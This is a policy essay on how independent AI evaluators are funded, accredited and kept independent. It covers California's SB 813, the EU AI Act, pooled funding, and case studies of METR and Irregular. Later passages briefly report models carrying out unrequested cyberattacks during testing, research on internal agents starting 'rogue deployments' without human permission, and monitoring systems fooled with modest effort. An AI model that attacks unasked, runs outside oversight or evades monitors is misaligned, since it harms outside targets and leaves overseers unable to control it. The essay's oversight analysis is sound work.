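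The companion law lets auditors seek further recognition as "independent verification organizations". Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can obtain this status. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and explain the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must also consider whether applicants are free of control by the company they assess. They may charge that company market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on their findings.

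The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, covering conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each organisation must also report changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature every year. Illinois has no equivalent of either rule. But SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations or to have any audit.

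An earlier draft gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

A certificate that protected companies in court would have been worth a lot of money, so they would have looked for the most lenient organisation willing to issue one. With that protection removed, companies have less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to hire one at all.

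Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, sponsored the bill. AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The July version described in that analysis would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The legislature later dropped the commission and gave a narrower job to the existing agency.

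### Europe can appoint its own experts

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when a company's documents don't show whether it is complying, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf, including members of the scientific panel that advises it.

The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

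The British and American arrangements lack this power, and evaluators working under them need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. But the Commission's power is meant for cases where it already has a reason to investigate, so it may not give evaluators regular work.

Appointed experts must be independent of AI providers, which could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators. FAR.AI, for example, advises the AI Office on weapons risks but also works with developers. It might therefore be allowed to write the Commission's tests but not to carry out an evaluation under Article 92.

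Separately, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out when developers need an independent assessment, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out.

### Proposals for a pool and a clearinghouse

Many independent assessors are small, so a single developer's fees can become a large part of their income. Tech Policy Press argues that this makes their funding fragile and gives them a conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body to stand between the two sides. It would work like this:

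1. The federal government sets up the clearinghouse and gives it direct oversight of AI auditing firms.
2. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits the auditors that meet them.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors and help new ones enter the market.
4. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns an auditor to it.

Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this to financial auditing, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts. They don't want a federal agency to do all the testing, because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to leave agencies less expert and more exposed to party politics.

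They overstate the problem slightly when they say that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by developers or by vendors the developers chose. This fairly describes the private market, but UK AISI and CAISI also test models, although even they depend on developers for access.

The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the proposal because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. The companies that most need an outside auditor may be the least likely to join. An Illinois-style law would help if lawmakers changed it to require developers to use an auditor from the clearinghouse.

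#### Letting the industry regulate itself

A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its own members and usually disciplines those that break them. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for stockbrokers, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Jay Clayton used to chair. Clayton is one of four officials who lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and he may allow AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

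An industry body of AI developers could start quickly and use its members' technical knowledge. It could require them to use an auditor from an approved list, and expel those that refused. But the developers would write the standards that the auditors checked, and perhaps choose the list as well. Without a regulator overseeing the body, an evaluator would depend on all the large developers together rather than on one.

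Crowell & Moring warns that the accord may also raise antitrust concerns because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

#### Anthropic's version

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The developer would still choose the evaluator, as in Illinois, but the evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report, saying whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the risk estimate. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's behavior during the review.

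Anthropic's proposal has stronger publication terms than the law Illinois passed a few weeks earlier, which leaves it to the developer to release the report. Anthropic already works with several evaluators, so it would probably find its proposed law easier to comply with than a smaller competitor would, but that advantage doesn't make the publication terms less useful.

### Direct payment and a pool compared

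Pooled funding changes what developers can threaten to do to evaluators, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five developers together spend $10 million a year on evaluation, with the larger companies paying more, and five evaluators have no other income.

If developers pay evaluators directly, each developer hires one evaluator. Under pooled funding, every evaluator gets $2 million a year and assesses a developer chosen by lottery.

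| Developer | Annual payment | Income its own evaluator loses if it ends a direct contract | Income every evaluator loses if it leaves the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 million | 100% | 40% |
| B | $3 million | 100% | 30% |
| C | $1.5 million | 100% | 15% |
| D | $1 million | 100% | 10% |
| E | $0.5 million | 100% | 5% |

When developers pay their evaluators directly, even the smallest developer can put its evaluator out of business. The developer loses nothing by doing so, because it can hire a replacement and still tell the public that it has an independent auditor.

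A developer in the pool can't cut funding only to the evaluator that criticised it. If developer A leaves over a bad report, income falls from $2 million to $1.2 million for every evaluator, including the four that never criticised A. A also loses its place in the scheme, and reporters would ask why it left.

An evaluator can get some of this protection by finding more clients. If one of five clients paying equal fees left, it would lose 20% of its income, the same as if one of five equal contributors left a pool. But under direct payment the lost fee would go to a competitor, so other evaluators would profit from being less critical, whereas a contributor leaving the pool would reduce funding for all of them.

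The lottery also stops developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. If developers could choose their own and one of the five evaluators was known to be lenient, all five developers might try to hire it. In a lottery, each developer has a one-in-five chance of getting it in any year, and a 4% chance of getting it two years running.

The pool still leaves A with a lot of power. Compulsory contributions would remove the threat to leave, and a year's notice or a $4 million reserve would give the evaluators a year to adjust. Equal fees would cut A's share to 20%, but E would pay four times as much as before.

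Pooled funding doesn't help with access, because any of the five can still refuse to hand over a model or can answer the evaluator's questions slowly. It also creates a new threat, because whoever runs the pool can remove an evaluator from the list and take away all its income at once.

### Objections and replies

**There are too few qualified evaluators.** METR has a few dozen staff, and the accord alone left six companies looking for auditors by the end of December. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois left about a year and a half to build the expertise its audits will need.

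Supporters can reply that the shortage results partly from unreliable demand. Few people will start an evaluation firm without knowing somebody will pay for its work, and a legal requirement or a pool of fees would give them that assurance. Illinois also lets an auditor qualify by contracting with technical experts, so an established audit firm could check records and procedures while a few specialists judged the technical parts.

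This reply is more convincing for audits of procedures than for tests of dangerous abilities, which need rarer skills. New firms would probably recruit from the developers, so a rapid expansion could add to the conflicts of interest that METR already struggles with.

Accreditation is too slow. California has until 1 January 2028 to publish its accreditation criteria, and Illinois's audits begin the same day, so developers may have to choose their first Illinois auditors before California has accredited anyone. Even criteria finished on time could quickly go out of date, because the length of checkable tasks that models can complete has been growing at least several-fold a year.

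An accreditor can reduce this problem by judging things that change slowly, such as an evaluator's staff, record-keeping and conflict-of-interest rules. It can leave the choice of tests to the evaluator and review that choice each year. SB 813 partly does this and requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. A government that needs accredited evaluators quickly could also give experienced ones provisional accreditation.

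**An official list could shut out critics.** California's agency will have to consider removing an organisation for conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity, objectivity or competence. Officials need a power like this, but they could misuse it against an evaluator that embarrassed them or a local company. A federal list would be more exposed to politics. If the Washington Post's sources were right, the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic, and it could object to an evaluator for the same reason.

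Developers could also influence a list through the agency's working groups, which SB 813 requires to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge would be useful, but they might favour criteria that suit the evaluators their companies already use.

The best protection is to limit what the list controls. State designation is optional in California, so an evaluator without it can still test models and publish its findings. Removal by a clearinghouse could cost an evaluator its income, so the clearinghouse would need firmer safeguards. It would have to give written reasons, allow an appeal to someone outside the organization, and pay for work already under way.

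## Does working with government make an evaluator more independent?

Developers decide who tests their unreleased models, and they pay many of the testers. Supporters and critics of government involvement both see this as a problem. They disagree about whether working with a government reduces developers' influence over an evaluator or only adds the government's influence to it.

### The case that it helps

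Public money can replace developers' money, as the Federation of American Scientists argues for federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their agreements with sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for income and have no stake in how the government classifies a model. Donations can also replace developers' money, but Tech Policy Press called them too unpredictable and too small for the field to grow on.

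In the federation's example, though, the centres are independent of developers because of the restriction on outside work, and public money alone wouldn't be enough. Irregular, for example, has worked for the British government and for several developers, any of which could still take its business elsewhere. The research centres also work with the agencies whose standard they would assess, so they would not be independent of the government.

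METR is an exception to the complaint about donations. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, about seven times CAISI's annual budget. Few evaluators could raise that much, and for a less well-known one, a government contract may be the only alternative to a contract with a developer.

A developer may also find it harder to turn away a government than a nonprofit. After the Hugging Face break-in, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, complained that the only people known to have examined it did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". According to the news site Common Dreams, they want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Working with such a body would let METR benefit from legal powers that no nonprofit could have by itself.

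The existing institutes lack those powers, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. Companies want to stay on good terms with governments, but that desire can hurt an evaluator as well as help it. In September 2026, British state backing didn't protect UK AISI when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it.

Supporters can also argue that a finding is harder to hide when two organisations have it, though UK AISI's reasons for having many testers were mainly scientific. SecureBio's reasoning is closer to this argument. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

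Two episodes from 2026 support this argument. UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra carrying out attacks that nobody had asked for, a problem that didn't appear in OpenAI's own test. In the other episode, Claude models attacked real targets during Irregular's evaluations, and Irregular's spokesperson denied that the incidents involved "a sophisticated cyber action". The Record pointed out that this didn't fit Anthropic's account, in which an agent went to "extensive lengths" to attack PyPI, a public library of software. Anthropic, the developer, was franker than Irregular, the evaluator, so the second account came from a company rather than a government.

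Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked in an interview with the Associated Press what role government testing plays if developers also hire their own evaluators. It would be useful for a government institute to check those evaluators' conclusions, but the public would benefit only if the institute published its findings.

### The case that it doesn't

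Public funding doesn't give an evaluator access to unreleased models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with them. Henry Papadatos, the executive director of SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' openness about incidents was good but depended only on "their goodwill", which he considered insufficient.

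A government can pass a law requiring developers to provide access, as the European Union has done for certain investigations. Until other governments have similar powers, an evaluator with a public contract has to ask the developer for access like any other evaluator.

METR has won better publication terms from developers without a law requiring them. Its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Some later agreements required METR to submit reports for the company's approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to block the report.

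Governments also have their own reasons to please developers, which is why the critics in the Associated Press report worried about CAISI's findings. President Trump's first two AI advisers in his second term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from technology investment, and the White House promises "continued U.S. leadership" in AI. A bad test result for an American company is awkward for a government with that aim. A government may also want to use the company's models in its armed forces or host the company's next data centre.

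But governments don't always favour developers. The Trump administration quarrelled bitterly with Anthropic, and an evaluator that relied on the administration for money might have felt pressure to judge Anthropic too harshly. UK AISI has also published unflattering results about American models, despite the British government's interest in AI investment.

The AI Security Institute has a more ordinary reason to be lenient with developers. It says it works with them both to inform governments and to help the companies strengthen their systems. These aims are usually compatible, but a tester that wants a company to keep inviting it back may prefer to report a weakness privately and take no further action.

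Officials can also stop findings from being published, as the halt to CAISI's reports showed. The AI Security Institute publishes much more, but says it can't disclose all its methods and research aims because its work is sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists expects American agencies to become less independent, so working with them is unlikely to make an evaluator more independent.

America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a law that would protect CAISI's mission from "political turnover" and authorise the centre to carry out "the Administration's AI priorities". Those two aims conflict whenever a new administration has different priorities.

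Defenders of government testing can reply that nonprofits also withhold information, and that a public body has to answer to elected politicians. Budd and Democrats questioned White House officials about CAISI's missing reports, while no senator has a similar responsibility for what METR leaves out. But their letters hadn't ended the halt by November, so this accountability is slow at best.

### Replacing one dependency or adding another

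Government money may replace a developer's money or add to it. Suppose an evaluator gets 60% of its income from one developer and 40% from donors. If a government contract replaces the developer's money, the developer can no longer threaten the evaluator's income, but an official can now cut 60% of it.

If the evaluator keeps the developer and adds a government contract of the same size, each of them provides 37.5% of a larger income. Neither could do as much damage alone as the developer could before. But the evaluator now depends on two clients, and if it has hired staff for the extra work, losing either one will put it in serious trouble.

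The effect on publication depends on whether the partners can publish separately. Suppose a nonprofit and an institute would each suppress one in five unwelcome findings, for unrelated reasons. If they write a joint report that either can block, the chance that a finding stays hidden is:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

If each may publish alone, a finding stays hidden only when both suppress it:

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

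Working alone, the nonprofit would have hidden 20%. Adding the government partner nearly doubles suppression if the two issue a joint report, but cuts it by four-fifths if they report separately. If the developer can also silence both testers one time in ten, the figures rise to about 42% for the joint report and 14% for separate ones.

Real partners' reasons are usually related, because both may fear losing access to the same developer's next model. Separate reports therefore help less than the example suggests.

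Governments also depend on evaluators, but less so as the market grows. Rethink Priorities probably had a strong negotiating position in 2024, when Find a Tender listed it as the only possible supplier. The DSIT contract of July 2025 had 18 bidders, so if one insisted on a right to publish, DSIT might have been able to choose another that didn't.

### METR's refusal of payment

METR accepts no payment for assessing the risks of advanced AI. SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses whether it received money. Apollo Research charges a market price, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on older industries.

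METR refuses developers' money but accepts it from UK AISI and the European AI Office. There is good reason for this distinction, since METR usually assesses developers, not governments. But METR also plans to review UK AISI's July accident. METR says that independent funding helps keep its research accurate, and in that review the same reasoning would apply to UK AISI's money as much as to a developer's.

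Apollo Research doesn't accept miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it runs evaluations for. If METR followed this rule, it couldn't review the accident for UK AISI while receiving separate grants from the institute. METR could turn down UK AISI's money until the review is over, or at least publish the amount. Given its recent fundraising, METR could probably afford to wait.

METR also accepts free access to developers' models. A government could pay for access to publicly available models instead, because METR could buy it like any other customer. But METR can't use an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, no matter how much a government would pay.

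### Three evaluators compared

The table applies the four kinds of independence to METR, Rethink Priorities UK and Irregular. "Unknown" marks gaps in the public record.

| | METR | Rethink Priorities UK | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly donations. No payment from developers, but free use of their models. Some money from UK AISI and the European AI Office. Unknown: how much each gives | £5 million UK AISI contract. Unknown: its share of the organisation's income | Venture investment and sales. Has worked for developers and the UK government. Unknown: how much each pays |
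| Access to models | Each developer decides. METR has tested unreleased and internal models | Unknown: whether it tests unreleased models itself or writes tests for UK AISI to run | Works directly with developers. Unknown: its rights if a developer refuses |
| Staff | Some came from developers or have friends there. METR promises to disclose conflicts that remain | Unknown: who does the work and what ties they have | Unknown: how it handles staff conflicts |
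| Publication | Developers couldn't block its 2026 risk report but could remove their own confidential information | Unknown: the terms of this contract | Developers publish some of its results. Unknown: whether it can publish without their consent |

METR still depends most on developers, who give it access, and it now has a government funder as well. Losing that funder would probably do METR little harm, because donors provide most of its income.

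Rethink Priorities UK may not depend on AI developers at all. If UK AISI's staff run the tests it writes, it doesn't need money or models from the companies, but it does depend on the institute to use the tests properly and report the results. It also has a long relationship with the institute. Before the £5 million award recorded by DSIT, the wider organisation had won at least three smaller UK AISI contracts, including one for forecasting AI risks with a final value of £66,201 (Contracts Finder, 2024). However, Rethink Priorities works on many subjects besides AI, so the institute may provide only a modest part of its income.

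Irregular depends on developers and investors. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million in funding, led by the investment firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and describes the company as a partner to the UK government on testing models' hacking abilities. Irregular says it works "side by side" with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*.

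In September 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation and named those three developers and Meta as customers. This comes from a copy of the article on the jobs site Simplify, so it is weaker evidence than the company's own account. Investors who pay that price will expect sales to grow, and the developers are obvious buyers. Known British contracts worth about £1.2 million wouldn't free Irregular from the pressure to sell to them.

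### Questions to ask about a published evaluation

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and for other testers to repeat it where feasible. A reader who wants to judge the evaluator's independence also needs to know who had power over the work:

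1. Who paid for the evaluation, and what share of the evaluator's income comes from the developer and from government?
2. Who granted access, and did the evaluator see the version of the model that mattered?
3. Who could have stopped the evaluation or the report, and would readers have found out?
4. Who could remove material, and does the report explain whether the removals affect its conclusions?
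5. Who did the work, and what jobs, shares or close relationships connect them to the developer or the government?
6. Who chose the tests and wrote the conclusions?
7. What would the evaluator lose by publishing a worse result?
8. Has anyone else tested the same thing and published separately?

Google DeepMind's double-blind tests in August 2026 involved both a nonprofit, AVERI, and Singapore's government institute. But the tests were a trial of a method on a model that was already public, so Google had less reason to suppress the results than it would have had before a launch.

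METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a harder test of independence, although it isn't a joint report. METR lists UK AISI as a funder, but the report's summary names only the four developers as participants. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

METR took no payment from the companies. It hasn't published what share of its income comes from UK AISI, so that share could be large, though METR describes itself as funded by donations. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, read their raw reasoning and see confidential information about how staff used and monitored them.

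No company could veto the final text. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the pilot without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left.

Companies could remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR noted removals only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that it had not noted the removal of some interesting supporting details. SecureBio's rules are stricter on one point, since they don't let developers remove a result just because it is unfavourable.

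One contributor, Tom Cunningham, had recently worked at OpenAI, but this wasn't in the report's standard checklist. METR wrote the conclusions itself and made minor edits after the companies saw the draft. It also avoided drawing attention to differences between the companies and dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

METR said its work depends on "strong working relationships" with companies and that this had affected some of its decisions. A reader commented under the report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator." That imbalance may be changing, since six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

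METR doesn't mention another organisation repeating the assessment in its summary. UK AISI would be a natural candidate to repeat it, but would need the same access from all four companies.

METR still published an unwelcome conclusion, that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. That conclusion is credible because METR relied on the companies and so had little to gain from exaggerating the risk to them. There is more reason to be cautious about what the report leaves out, such as a judgement of which company was the least safe.

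METR took no payment from developers but still held back to protect its access to them. An evaluator that replaced developers' fees with a government contract would still face that pressure.

### What evidence would settle the question

A good test would be to compare how often evaluators with and without government backing publish unwelcome findings, but nobody appears to have done this. Counting published reports wouldn't be enough, because an evaluator that withholds half its bad results can look as open as one that found fewer.

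Researchers would need a register that lists each evaluation before testing starts. UK AISI already does something similar internally. In 2024 it described writing down its methods and the overall form of the expected results before it receives a model. If the institute and the nonprofits published those plans once a model was public, outsiders could see which results never appeared. Secret tests would still be missing, so the register should at least include their number.

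The comparison would also need enough cases. Suppose each group had 10 unwelcome findings, and the government-backed evaluators published 8 while the others published 5. If the two groups were equally open, a gap at least that large would still appear about 35% of the time. With 40 findings in each group and the same percentages published, it would appear about 1% of the time. The evaluators would also need to be testing for similar dangers, because a government has better reasons to withhold a finding about weapons than one about a model that cheats on tests.

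It is also unclear whether developers punish evaluators for bad news, and whether government backing protects them. METR's record offers a little evidence. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems "with modest effort". METR published weaknesses from that exercise in March and its rogue deployment findings in May, and still evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release. In October, METR published vulnerabilities that it and Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's monitoring.

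Those companies evidently didn't shut METR out, and no institute is known to have intervened on its behalf. But METR is unusually well known and had softened some of what it wrote. A small evaluator that published a harsher report without government backing would be a better test of whether developers retaliate.
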